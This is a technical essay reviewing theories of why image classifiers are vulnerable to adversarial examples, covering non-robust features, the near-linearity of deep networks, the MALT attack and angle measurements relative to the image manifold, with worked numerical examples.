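A feature is a function of the input that is correlated with the class, such as how furry a picture is. Suppose that classes A and B are equally common and that n independent features describe each picture. Feature xᵢ follows a bell curve with standard deviation sᵢ in both classes, centred on +μᵢ in class A and on −μᵢ in class B. The logarithm of the odds in favour of A is then

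Σ [(xᵢ + μᵢ)² − (xᵢ − μᵢ)²] / 2sᵢ² = 2 Σ (μᵢ/sᵢ²) xᵢ.

The best possible classifier is therefore linear, with weights proportional to μᵢ/sᵢ². If all the features have the same standard deviation, this is the nearest-centroid classifier again.

The weight is the product of μᵢ/sᵢ and 1/sᵢ. The ratio μᵢ/sᵢ measures how well the feature separates the classes, and it doesn't depend on the feature's units. The factor 1/sᵢ amplifies the feature to the scale of the others. If two features separate the classes equally well but one varies over a distance 100 times smaller, the best classifier gives that one 100 times the weight.

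In an invented example with two features, shape and texture, the class means are (5, 0.1) for A and (−5, −0.1) for B. The standard deviations are 5 for shape and 0.02 for texture. Shape is a mediocre guide to the class because the two bell curves overlap a good deal. Texture is an excellent guide because the class means are ten standard deviations apart, but they differ by only 0.2.

The best weights are 5/25 = 0.2 for shape and 0.1/0.0004 = 250 for texture. The score at the mean of class A is 0.2 × 5 + 250 × 0.1 = 26, and the weight vector has length 250, so the mean is 26/250 = 0.104 from the boundary. Half the distance between the class means is much larger, at 5.0. The shortest attack changes almost only texture, and its direction is 88.8° from the line joining the means.

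A classifier that ignored texture would be much harder to attack but much less accurate. The table shows what happens as the weight on texture rises.

| Weight on texture per unit of weight on shape | Clean accuracy | Distance from a class mean to the boundary | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 5.0 | 83.1% |
| 10 | 88.5% | 0.60 | 78.7% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 0.20 | 50.0% |
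| 100 | 99.7% | 0.15 | 17.7% |
| 1,250 (the best weights) | over 99.9999% | 0.104 | under 0.001% |

As the weight on texture increases, most of the loss in distance to the boundary happens early. Raising the weight from 0 to 10 adds about four percentage points of accuracy but cuts the distance to less than an eighth of what it was. Accuracy under attack falls more slowly at first, because shape still dominates the score.

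For the best classifier, the distance from a class mean to the boundary is M times the standard deviation of the data along the weight vector, where M² = Σ μᵢ²/sᵢ². Accuracy depends only on M. In the example, M is 5.1 and the standard deviation along the weight vector is 0.0204, so the distance is 0.104. Shrinking every feature tenfold would make every attack ten times shorter without changing M or the accuracy, so even a highly accurate classifier can be vulnerable to arbitrarily short attacks.

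This boundary is as strongly tilted as the ones that Tanay and Griffin studied, and it satisfies their condition that tiny attacks require a direction in which the data hardly vary. But they blamed strong tilt on overfitting, and this boundary is not overfitted. More training pictures would bring a learner closer to the weights (0.2, 250). An L2 penalty could reduce the tilt, but in this example that would lower accuracy on new pictures.

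### The same attack in other units

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation moves the class means to (1, 5) and (−1, −5) and gives both features a standard deviation of 1. The classes are now spherical, so the best classifier is the nearest-centroid classifier. Its weight vector, (1, 5), points along the line joining the means, and each mean is 5.1 from the boundary, half the distance between the means.

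Rescaling the features changes the units but not the classifier's decision for any picture. The attack of length 0.104 changes texture by 5.2 standard deviations. It is almost perpendicular to the line joining the means in the original units, but only about 11° from that line in the rescaled coordinates.

A network can do this rescaling in its early layers, in effect stretching the space of inputs 250 times more along texture than along shape. That would fit Su and colleagues' finding that attacked pictures land near the centre of another class in a network's last layer, even though their pixels barely change. Other mechanisms could produce the same movement, so the finding doesn't show that real networks do this because of the scale of predictive features.

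The rescaled coordinates are at least as natural as the original ones for predicting the class. But the original coordinates matter for describing an attack, because the attacker's limit is a distance in pixel values, which also roughly measures what a person notices.

The example also shows how the classifier might be right. If a picture at the mean of class A is moved by 0.2, to a shape of 5 and a texture of −0.1, its texture becomes typical of class B and is ten standard deviations from the mean of class A. Its shape is only two standard deviations from the mean of class B, so the picture belongs to B according to the statistics of the data. A person who judges by shape would still assign it to A, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability "human-centric."

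The example fits real pictures less well because it treats shape and texture as independent within each class. In the example, an A-like shape with a B-like texture is uncommon but possible, whereas a collection of photographs never includes an airplane covered in faint fox fur. Kilcher said in the interview that an attack moves a picture in a direction that the training data never covered, so his view is closer to that of Shamir and colleagues than his disagreement with them suggests. Features can be predictive in ordinary pictures even if the attacker combines them in ways that no ordinary picture does.

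### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They first shift and rescale every feature f so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Writing E for the average over the data, they distinguish three cases:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for a positive number ρ, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ. Its sign then tends to agree with the label.
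- It is γ-robustly useful if it still has an average of at least γ after the attacker has done the most harm, that is, if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the minimum is over all permitted perturbations δ.
- It is a useful, non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

When attacks have an L2 length of at most ε, a feature in the two-feature example has a usefulness of μ/√(μ² + s²) and a robust usefulness of (μ − ε)/√(μ² + s²). Shape has a usefulness of 0.71 and texture 0.98. With attacks of length 0.2, shape's robust usefulness is still 0.68, but texture's is −0.98, which means texture now predicts the wrong class almost perfectly. With attacks of length 0.05, texture's robust usefulness is 0.49, so it counts as robust.

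A feature's robustness therefore depends on the set of perturbations considered. Because the definitions give every feature the same variance, the feature's scale appears only in the attacker's term, which depends on the size of ε relative to μ. In this example, Kilcher's explanation, which emphasizes small features, and the definition of non-robust features describe the same situation.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is broader than the intuition behind it. It also covers combinations of a robust, useful feature with a useless one that an attacker can easily change. The score of the tilted classifier with coordinates a and b is an example. Only a differs between the classes, and b is always zero. At a deviation angle of 89°, the score is highly useful, but an attacker can reverse it with a step of less than 0.06. The definition therefore counts the score as a useful,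 non-robust feature, even though b, the coordinate it is sensitive to, has nothing to do with the class.

So the definition can't distinguish the feature-scaling explanation from the tilted boundary. Ilyas and colleagues rely on an experiment instead. They trained networks only on adversarial examples with wrong labels, and the networks could still classify ordinary pictures. This shouldn't happen if the sensitive part of each feature carried no information.

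A second experiment supports the claim that the training data matter. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a new version of each CIFAR-10 training picture. They adjusted the new picture's pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the network's last layer before the output. They wanted to keep the features that the robust network uses and remove the predictive value of all others. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. This network had good accuracy on unmodified test pictures and kept good accuracy under attack.

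Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust classifier when it uses suitable pictures. It is less clear why, because the pictures were made using a robust network, which may have given them other properties besides a choice of features, such as smoother patterns or larger gaps between the classes. Ilyas and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out adversarial examples with other causes.

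### Two ways to measure distance

The Gaussian analysis by Ilyas and colleagues extends the two-feature example to any number of features, including correlated ones. Inputs of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y · μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. They train the classifier by maximum likelihood, choosing the μ and Σ under which the training data are most probable. The classifier's natural measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step in standard deviations of the data along that step's direction. The attacker's steps are measured by the L2 norm, so in directions where the data vary little, a step with a small L2 norm covers a large Mahalanobis distance.

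Their first theorem puts a number on this mismatch. They let the attacker choose any perturbation but charge a price C for its size, with C high enough to keep perturbations finite. If σ² is the variance of the data along one of the principal directions of Σ, the attack raises the loss by the sum, over all these directions, of

(Cσ² / (Cσ² − 1))² − 1.

Each term grows without limit as σ² falls toward 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when every direction has the same variance, because the two measures of distance then agree up to a constant factor. With C = 4, the increase is about 1.6 for two directions of variance 1 each, but about 35 for variances of 1.7 and 0.3, which have the same total.

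The theorem explains why the loss is sensitive to small changes better than it explains why the classifier makes mistakes. The loss measures how improbable an input is under its own class, and the class means don't appear in the formula. Moving an input along a low-variance direction raises this loss even if that direction doesn't help distinguish the classes. Whether the predicted class also changes depends on the weights μᵢ/sᵢ² and the input's distance to the decision boundary.

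Their second theorem describes what the classifier learns if it trains against the attacker. It still learns the true means, but it behaves as though the data varied more than they do. Along a direction with variance σ², it uses the value

σ²/2 + c + √(cσ² + σ⁴/4),

where c is zero without an attacker and grows with the size of the attacks. The formula holds for sufficiently small attacks and for a slightly simplified version of the problem, which becomes exact very quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

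The learned variance is close to the true variance σ² when σ² is much larger than c, and is about c when σ² is much smaller. This limits how much the classifier amplifies small features. Two dimensions are too few for the theorem, but the formula still shows the effect on shape and texture. With c = 0.01, the learned variance of texture rises from 0.0004 to 0.0122, and its weight falls from 250 to about 8.2, while the weight on shape stays at 0.2. The distance from a class mean to the boundary doubles to 0.22, and accuracy on clean pictures drops to 96.4%.

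In a third theorem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, training against the attacker turns the gradient toward the line joining the class means. With the numbers above, the angle between them falls only from 88.8° to 87.5°, so a classifier can become noticeably more robust while its attacks stay almost perpendicular to that line.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Ilyas and colleagues loosely based their definitions on a different model, which Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described in 2018. In it, one feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability p and otherwise has the opposite sign. The other d features follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small value +η for one class and on −η for the other.

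With p = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the reliable feature alone gives 95% accuracy, and an attacker can't reverse it without changing it by more than 1. A single weak feature gives only 51.2% accuracy, but the average of all 10,000 gives 99.87%, because their noise mostly cancels and their small shifts are all in the same direction.

An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move each weak feature's average from +0.03 to −0.03. This change is only 6% of a standard deviation per feature, but it reduces accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%.

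A cleverer combination of the features doesn't solve the problem, because the attack gives the weak features the same distribution they have in the opposite class. An attacked picture of class +1 whose reliable feature is correct is therefore statistically identical to a clean picture of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to label such clean pictures −1, so it also labels the attacked picture −1.

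The clean pictures with a misleading reliable feature make up a share 1 − p of the data. A classifier with a total error rate of e can get at most a fraction e/(1 − p) of them wrong, and those errors are exactly the cases in which it would resist the attack on the common kind of picture. Including the rarer kind as well, its accuracy under attack is at most

e · p/(1 − p).

With p = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack. This limit holds for every classifier, linear or not, and for any amount of training data. A classifier must use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy, and using them makes it vulnerable.

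Unlike texture, which hardly varies at all, each weak feature varies a lot, and only the gap between its class averages is small. The attack therefore works by the mechanism that Goodfellow and colleagues described, in which thousands of tiny changes add up in a nearly linear score. This also agrees with the centroid explanation. The attack changes 10,000 coordinates by 0.06 each, giving it an L2 norm of 6, and it covers the entire gap between the class averages of the weak features. Including the reliable feature, the class centroids are about 6.3 apart, compared with about 141 for two random pictures, and the attack lies only 17° from the line joining the centroids.

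We therefore can't infer the angle between an attack and the line joining the class centroids just from knowing that the attacker can reverse predictive features. The attack is nearly perpendicular to that line if one compact feature predicts the class, and nearly parallel to it if thousands of noisy features do.

Outside these models, whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on what the data contain. In the 2023 interview, Kilcher said that one can't prevent adversarial examples without affecting accuracy, but added that this depends on what accuracy means. If an accurate classifier is one that agrees with people on anything they might look at, a network that relies on texture people can't see is not accurate. He expects fewer adversarial examples as networks come to perceive pictures more as people do. In both models, accuracy on data like the training data conflicts with stability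 under changes that people ignore.

### Why would some features be less robust than others?

In the 2021 version of their paper, Shamir and colleagues objected that Ilyas and colleagues don't clearly explain what makes some features more robust than others. Without that explanation, "non-robust feature" may be just a name for whatever an attack changes. Shamir and colleagues added that their own account doesn't necessarily contradict that of Ilyas and colleagues.

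In the Gaussian models, a feature is fragile if the gap between its class averages, measured in the attacker's units, is small compared with the permitted perturbation. Researchers can measure that gap from the images before training any network, so this definition isn't circular as long as the features are known in advance.

A deep network constructs its own features, which are curved functions of the pixels. Over a short distance, changing such a feature f by an amount t takes a perturbation of length t/‖∇f‖₂, where ∇f is the feature's input gradient. For features with a variance of 1, a small scale is therefore the same as a steep gradient. It is circular to explain steep gradients by small features and then identify small features by their steep gradients. The explanation needs independent evidence that photographs contain predictive features of small scale.

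The statistics of photographs make this plausible. Most of their contrast is in coarse patterns such as sky and ground, and fine detail is faint. As a rule of thumb, the standard deviation of a pattern is inversely proportional to its spatial frequency, the number of times it repeats across the picture. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the finest regular pattern repeats 16 times, so by this rule it varies about one-sixteenth as much as a pattern that repeats once. If both patterns predicted the class equally well, the attack on the fine one would be one-sixteenth as long. That difference is large, but much smaller than the factor of 250 between shape and texture. The rule also describes only how much photographs vary, not whether their fine detail predicts the class.

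Results on handwritten digits support this explanation less. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers for 3 against 7 leaned more toward low-variance directions only once the test error was rising, so these directions seem to have helped more with fitting the training set than with recognising new digits. Photographs may well differ, since fur and feathers are more useful for telling animals apart than the grain of a pen stroke is for telling digits apart.

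The Squiggles of Kindermans and Staats, in which a network has to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself, are a harder case for this explanation. One program draws every curve the same way, so outside the few pixels around a crossing, no faint texture distinguishes the classes. The network never saw a training picture twice, which leaves little room for overfitting, yet barely visible changes fooled it on most pictures. Either the network found a subtle predictive pattern in the drawings, or it was sensitive to changes unrelated to the class.

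Stevinson and colleagues describe interference between features that share directions within a layer, which can also make a useful feature fragile. A feature could differ over large distances between pictures and still be easy to reverse, because the weakness would lie in how the network stores it. Measuring the gap between class averages in pixel space would not reveal this weakness.

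## Whether trained networks are close to linear over the length of an attack

The linear explanation fits deep networks only if the gradient of the logits stays roughly the same from the original image to the adversarial example. Probabilities are unsuitable for this test because they level off near 0 and 1 even when the logits are perfectly linear.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error in predicting the change in a network's score from the starting gradient. When an attacker moves a picture in a straight line against that gradient, the actual change differs from the predicted change by at most a fraction r, so by at most 10% if r is 0.1. Here r is the largest difference between the starting gradient and any gradient along the way, divided by the length of the starting gradient.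 The score keeps falling as long as r is below 1, though perhaps more slowly than predicted, but the bound no longer guarantees a fall when r is above 1.

### Three distances

Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales of distance, which Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, apply to trained networks:

- At the microscopic scale, the perturbation is so short that no ReLU switches on or off. A ReLU network is exactly linear over this distance.
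- At the mesoscopic scale, the perturbation is about as long as a typical attack, which is much shorter than the picture itself when both are treated as arrows.
- At the macroscopic scale, the perturbation is about as long as the picture. Networks are plainly nonlinear over this distance.

A CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so the longest attack within the usual limit is about 6% as long as the image.

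An attack of mesoscopic length normally switches some ReLUs, but this need not change the gradient much. For example, in a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLUs with random weights, a sideways step of length 1 from an input of length 55 turns the input by about 1°. The chance that a given unit switches is this angle divided by 180°, or about 0.6%, so about 57 units switch. If their contributions to the gradient point in independent directions, r is only about 0.11, so a linear prediction is still quite accurate even though the step crosses dozens of linear pieces.

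### Early measurements

Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's ten logits while moving one image of a handwritten 4 forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction. The logits were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the wrong classifications were stable over a wide range of ε. This is good evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, but weaker evidence for near-linearity, since a maxout network is piecewise linear by design and the plot covers only one image.

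Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested three ImageNet networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. If a network were linear everywhere, its response to an adversarial perturbation alone would equal the change that the perturbation causes when added to an image. They found that the two were unrelated.

They then tested linearity near the picture. They drew a straight line from the score of the clean picture to its score after twice the perturbation, and compared the line's midpoint with the score after the perturbation itself. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than in the global test. But this doesn't show how well the gradient at the clean picture predicts the score, because the score can match the line at its midpoint and still curve on both sides, and the line's slope can differ from that gradient.

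Luo and colleagues also split perturbations into a part on the main object and a part on the background. For AlexNet, the object part alone reduced accuracy about as much as the whole perturbation, while the background part alone left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. They concluded that networks respond linearly to small changes on objects they recognise, where many ReLUs are active, and may respond nonlinearly elsewhere. This result is poor evidence for that conclusion, because the perturbations in that test were already concentrated on the object. A network that is linear over the whole picture, but steeper on the object, would give the same result.

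### Why random networks are nearly linear

For networks with random weights, near-linearity is a theorem. Bubeck and colleagues study the two-layer network that Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi later trained on data in a subspace, but leave its weights at their random starting values. With d inputs and k hidden units, its output is

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁ · x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ · x)) / √k,

where ψ is the activation function, such as a ReLU, and each a is +1 or −1 at random. The input has length √d, so its coordinates typically have size 1. With high probability, the network has three properties:

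1. The score f(x) has roughly constant size, however many inputs and units there are, because the random signs make the terms largely cancel. For ReLUs, it is typically about 0.7.
2. The gradient also has roughly constant length, again about 0.7 for ReLUs.
3. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. If ψ is smooth, the gradient changes at a rate of at most about 1/√d per unit of distance, apart from logarithmic factors.

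A single step of length about 1 is therefore enough to change the sign of f, and so the predicted class. With 3,072 inputs, that step is 1.8% of the input's length. This share shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is the L2 version of the √n growth in vulnerability that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found.

For smooth activations, the proof covers any width above a small minimum and below an exponential in d. For ReLUs, it requires the width k to be larger than about d log² d and smaller than about exp(d^0.24). These two conditions are far from practical network sizes, and if the proof's unspecified constants equal 1, no ReLU network with fewer than about a million inputs meets both.

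Experiments by Bubeck and colleagues suggest that the effect is much more general. They drew 100 random ReLU networks of each size and tried 100 inputs on each. With one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, a gradient step changed the sign of the output every time. The step size needed was about the same at all sizes. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough.

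Bubeck and colleagues also point out that one fixed direction, the sum of all the vectors aᵢwᵢ, works as an attack on different inputs. About half the units are active at any given input, so the gradient contains about half the terms of this sum and lies roughly 45° from it.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is too narrow compared with the widest. The difficult part is proving that the gradient is stable at every point in a ball around the input. The usual method checks a fine grid of points, but their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Bartlett and colleagues therefore use bottleneck layers, each narrower than every layer before it. After a layer with 100 units, the image of the ball has at most 100 dimensions, however many the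 input had. They use a new, much smaller grid there and continue to the next bottleneck. The narrowest layer also limits the size of the ball for which the proof works.

The proof again requires networks far wider than those used in practice. It assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the width of the widest layer and C is a constant. With one hidden layer, C = 1 and D = 3,072, this is more than 10²⁰⁰ units. But some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

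Other researchers have extended the theory to more kinds of random network. Montanari and Wu prove a one-step result for a broad class of activation functions in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022). Amit Daniely studied random convolutional networks in 2025, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also covers convolutional networks.

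Networks have random weights only at the start of training. Training raises the scores of correctly classified pictures, so the attack stays short only if the gradient grows too. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

### Trained networks bend along the attack

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that finds every point at which a ReLU network changes from one linear piece to another along a given line. They applied it to trained networks, along lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to FGSM examples that fooled the network. These lines crossed many pieces, typically more than lines of the same length in random directions. On one of the image sets, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks.

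Sotoudeh and Thakur say that this falsifies the core assumption of the linear explanation, which they take to be that a picture and its adversarial example lie on the same linear piece. The calculation with 57 switching units shows that this version of the assumption is too strict. They recognise this, and also compared the gradient at each picture with the gradients along the line. The average relative difference was more than 250%, far too large for the starting gradient to guarantee anything.

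This is the strongest evidence here against near-linearity in ordinary networks. Its weakness is that a few pictures with very small starting gradients can greatly raise an average of ratios. Every FGSM example in the comparison had fooled the network, so the starting gradient evidently gave the attacker a workable direction, even if it was a poor guide to how much the score would change.

Comparing a one-step attack (FGSM) with a many-step attack (PGD) is another test of linearity. If the score is linear, PGD can't improve on FGSM. So if both attacks aim at the same class and only PGD succeeds, the network must be nonlinear within the perturbation limit.

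Some networks are clearly not close to linear over the length of an attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM examples with their correct labels, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Aleksander Madry and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks trained against one-step attacks remain vulnerable to many-step attacks. Melamed and colleagues, who defend near-linearity, accept that the higher success rates of many-step attacks show that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at the mesoscopic scale.

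### An attack that assumes near-linearity

If networks are nearly linear, an attacker should be able to predict which class is easiest to reach. Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting (MALT) is based on this idea. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but the targeted attacks in AutoAttack try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Ranking classes by the linear estimate of the distance to their boundaries, which is the logit gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient, can give a different order from ranking them by logit. For example, a class whose logit is 2 below the predicted class's has an estimated distance of 2 if the gradient's length is 1, but a class 6 below has an estimated distance of only 0.6 if the length is 10.

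MALT calculates this distance for the 100 classes with the highest logits and targets the nearest nine with APGD, a form of PGD with an adaptive step size. On one ImageNet image where AutoAttack had failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit.

Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine robust networks, four for CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and five for ImageNet. MALT succeeded on every picture that AutoAttack did, and usually on a few more, so robust accuracy was between 0 and 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. MALT was about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet.

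MALT's speed advantage over AutoAttack is weak evidence of linearity. In the worst case, more than half of AutoAttack's computation goes into an attack that doesn't use gradients, and MALT leaves that attack out. A fairer comparison runs APGD on the same network with each way of choosing classes. On Swin-L, an image transformer, robust accuracy was 59.94% with classes chosen by logit and 59.84% with classes chosen by MALT, a difference of five images out of 5,000. The ranking is better evidence, because successful attacks hit MALT's top-ranked class more often than the class with the highest logit. But the ranking can be useful without the logits changing linearly, as long as the order of the distances is roughly right.

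Melamed and colleagues also measured the relative change in the gradient, on Swin-L for ImageNet and on a convolutional network for CIFAR-100. The change was very small in random directions and larger in the direction of the gradient, where it built up through many small changes. The average was nearly the same for both networks, although the ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many input values. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity, which they define as the change approaching zero as the number of inputs grows. Comparing two networks that also differ in design, training data and attack limit can't establish whether it does.

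In a few examples, the logits along an attack were close to the linear prediction. They looked less linear for a picture that had resisted AutoAttack. All these measurements come from networks trained to be robust, so they don't contradict what Sotoudeh and Thakur found in ordinary networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that robust training reduced the number of linear pieces along a line by up to a factor of five.

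Near-linearity is compatible with the dimpled manifold model, which Melamed and Shamir proposed with BenShmuel in 2021. A score can be exactly linear in the height above the manifold, whatever the shape of the dimples. The MALT paper shows that, under certain assumptions, a two-layer network trained on data in a subspace is nearly linear in directions perpendicular to that subspace. Linear logits along an attack are therefore not enough to distinguish the linear explanation from the dimpled one.

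### An experiment that changed the weights but not the curvature

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues tried to test the linear explanation with a controlled experiment. They trained small ReLU networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay and attacked them with FGSM. Weight decay had no consistent effect on accuracy under attack, but it clearly affected the networks' confidence. They concluded that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers, and that its effect on accuracy remained unproven.

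However, weight decay shrinks the weights, and a ReLU network with smaller weights is no less linear. If all the weights are halved in a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no thresholds, every logit shrinks to an eighth of its value, but the network makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. With two classes, a gap of 8 between the logits becomes a gap of 1, so the confidence falls from 99.97% to 73%. This could explain much of what they saw without any change in linearity.

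In another experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues replaced the linear last layer with one that has no linear weights, and dropped the requirement that the class probabilities add up to 1. These networks kept much higher accuracy under strong FGSM attacks. This experiment is closer to a test of linearity, but it changes two things at once. FGSM may also work badly on a more curved network, as with the RBF network of Goodfellow and colleagues, so the networks should be tested with a many-step attack as well.

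### A linear score need not be a sensitive one

Near-linearity makes an attack easy to find, because a single gradient gives the direction, but it doesn't make the gradient large enough for the attack to succeed. Suppose the score is exactly linear, the correct class leads by 5, and the attacker may change each input value by up to 8/255. If the L1 norm of the gradient is 1,000, the attacker can shift the score by 31 and the attack succeeds. If the norm is 100, the attacker can shift the score by only 3.1, so no attack within the limit succeeds.

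Bartlett and colleagues describe a 2019 training method by Chongli Qin and colleagues that uses linearity as a defence. It keeps the network nearly linear around each picture and makes it resist one-step attacks. If a network is nearly linear, an attacker gains little from taking more than one step. According to Bartlett and colleagues, Madry and colleagues instead treated local near-linearity as a cause of adversarial examples that training should remove.

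The claim that networks are "too linear" makes more sense over distances longer than an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can be constant around each training picture and still give different pictures different scores. A network that did this would be linear over the length of an attack, with a slope of zero, but strongly nonlinear between pictures.

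A network can also be vulnerable without being nearly linear. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves this for random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It shows that few active units switch off near a typical input, and that the ones still active keep the gradient above a fixed length. An attacker who follows the gradient in small enough steps therefore changes the sign of the score within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof allows the gradient to change direction along the way, because the attacker recalculates it after every step.

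Daniely and Schacham also attacked trained networks with two to eight layers that classified digits as odd or even. They rescaled the digits to a length of 28, and for most of the 1,000 they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away. This distance agrees with the predicted attack length, but because the attack took many steps, it doesn't test whether the path was straight.

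## Whether perpendicular perturbations refute the linear and centroid accounts

Even if a network's logits are nearly linear, an attack could go in almost any direction. In the 2021 version of their paper, Shamir and colleagues measured the direction of attacks and found it almost perpendicular to the image manifold. They took this as support for dimples and as evidence against the idea that an attack moves a picture toward another class. On photographs, however, a linear score predicts nearly the same measurements.

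### Measuring the angle

Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder to build a flat approximation of the manifold near each picture:

1. Compress the picture x to a code of k numbers, and decode it into a reconstruction x′.
2. Change one of the k numbers slightly, decode again, and record how the reconstruction changes.
3. Do the same for the other numbers. Together, the k recorded changes span a flat k-dimensional plane, the tangent plane, which stands in for the manifold near x.

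A perturbation d then has a part d_on in this plane and a part perpendicular to it. The norm ratio is

R = ‖d‖₂ / ‖d_on‖₂.

R is 1 for a perturbation in the plane and √2 for one at 45° to it, and it grows without limit as the perturbation approaches the perpendicular.

On average, a random vector's squared length is spread evenly over all n directions, so a share k/n of it lies in the plane and the vector's R is about √(n/k). This estimate is slightly too low when k is small, but not enough to matter here. Almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to a small plane in a large space, so a high R shows that a network's adversarial perturbations favor off-manifold directions only if R exceeds the random value. Shamir and colleagues also make this point.

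They used k = 16 for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. They say these autoencoders may use more dimensions than the true manifold has, in which case the true R would be higher. But fewer dimensions would also raise the random value. For CIFAR-10, it would rise from 4.9 to 12.4 with 20 dimensions, roughly the number Salvatore and colleagues estimated for one class.

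The reconstructions are also far from the pictures. The average L2 distance between x and x′ was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.76 for ImageNet. The 2022 revision by Shamir and colleagues gives the average length of an ordinary attack as 1.01, 0.3 and 0.149, respectively. The point where the plane touches the autoencoder's surface is thus about 26 times as far from the picture as the adversarial example is on CIFAR-10, and 260 times as far on ImageNet. R is still valid if the surface there runs parallel to the true manifold at x, but the experiments don't test whether it does.

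### Results on digits and photographs

Shamir and colleagues attacked test images with the L2 version of PGD, stopping as soon as the class changed, and calculated the average R. They also measured the effect of each perturbation's on-manifold part by itself, where effect means the increase in the target class's logit relative to the original class's logit. The last column gives the on-manifold part's share of the total effect.

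| Data | R of random vectors | R of attacks | Effect of the on-manifold part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% |

An R of 5.5 means an angle of about 80° to the plane. However, only the CIFAR-10 attacks are more perpendicular than random vectors, and only slightly. The MNIST attacks have 3.6 times as much of their squared length in the plane as random vectors do, and the ImageNet attacks have 1.4 times as much. Shamir and colleagues suggest that R is low on MNIST because a linear classifier can separate the digits well. They don't discuss why R is also below the random value on ImageNet.

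A nearly linear network could easily produce values like these. Work by Bartlett and colleagues implies that a ReLU network with random weights behaves almost like a random linear function around a given input. Its gradient should therefore have an R close to the random value.

In another experiment, Shamir and colleagues projected the gradient before each PGD step onto either the manifold's tangent plane (on-manifold attacks) or the directions perpendicular to it (off-manifold attacks). On-manifold attacks had to be 364% as long as ordinary attacks on MNIST, 623% on CIFAR-10 and 570% on ImageNet. Off-manifold attacks had to be only 103%, 101% and 102% as long.

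### What a linear score predicts

A short calculation, which Shamir and colleagues don't make, shows that any locally linear score with the same R would produce a similarly large gap between on-manifold and off-manifold attacks, so the gap is not independent support for the dimpled manifold.

Let g be the lead of the correct class over the target class, and let w be the gradient of that lead, which is constant if the score is linear. The shortest attack runs straight against w and has length g/‖w‖. Since the attack is parallel to w, its R is also ‖w‖/‖w_on‖, where w_on is the part of w in the tangent plane. Three predictions follow:

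- **The effect of the on-manifold part.** If the attack is −tw for some number t, it changes the score by −t‖w‖². Its on-manifold part, −tw_on, changes the score by −t‖w_on‖². The share is ‖w_on‖²/‖w‖², which equals 1/R².
- **The length of an on-manifold attack.** An attacker confined to the plane can use only the slope ‖w_on‖ and needs a length of g/‖w_on‖. That is R times the length of the ordinary attack.
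- **The length of an off-manifold attack.** By the Pythagorean theorem, the slope perpendicular to the plane is ‖w‖√(1 − 1/R²). The attack must therefore be 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times as long as the ordinary one.

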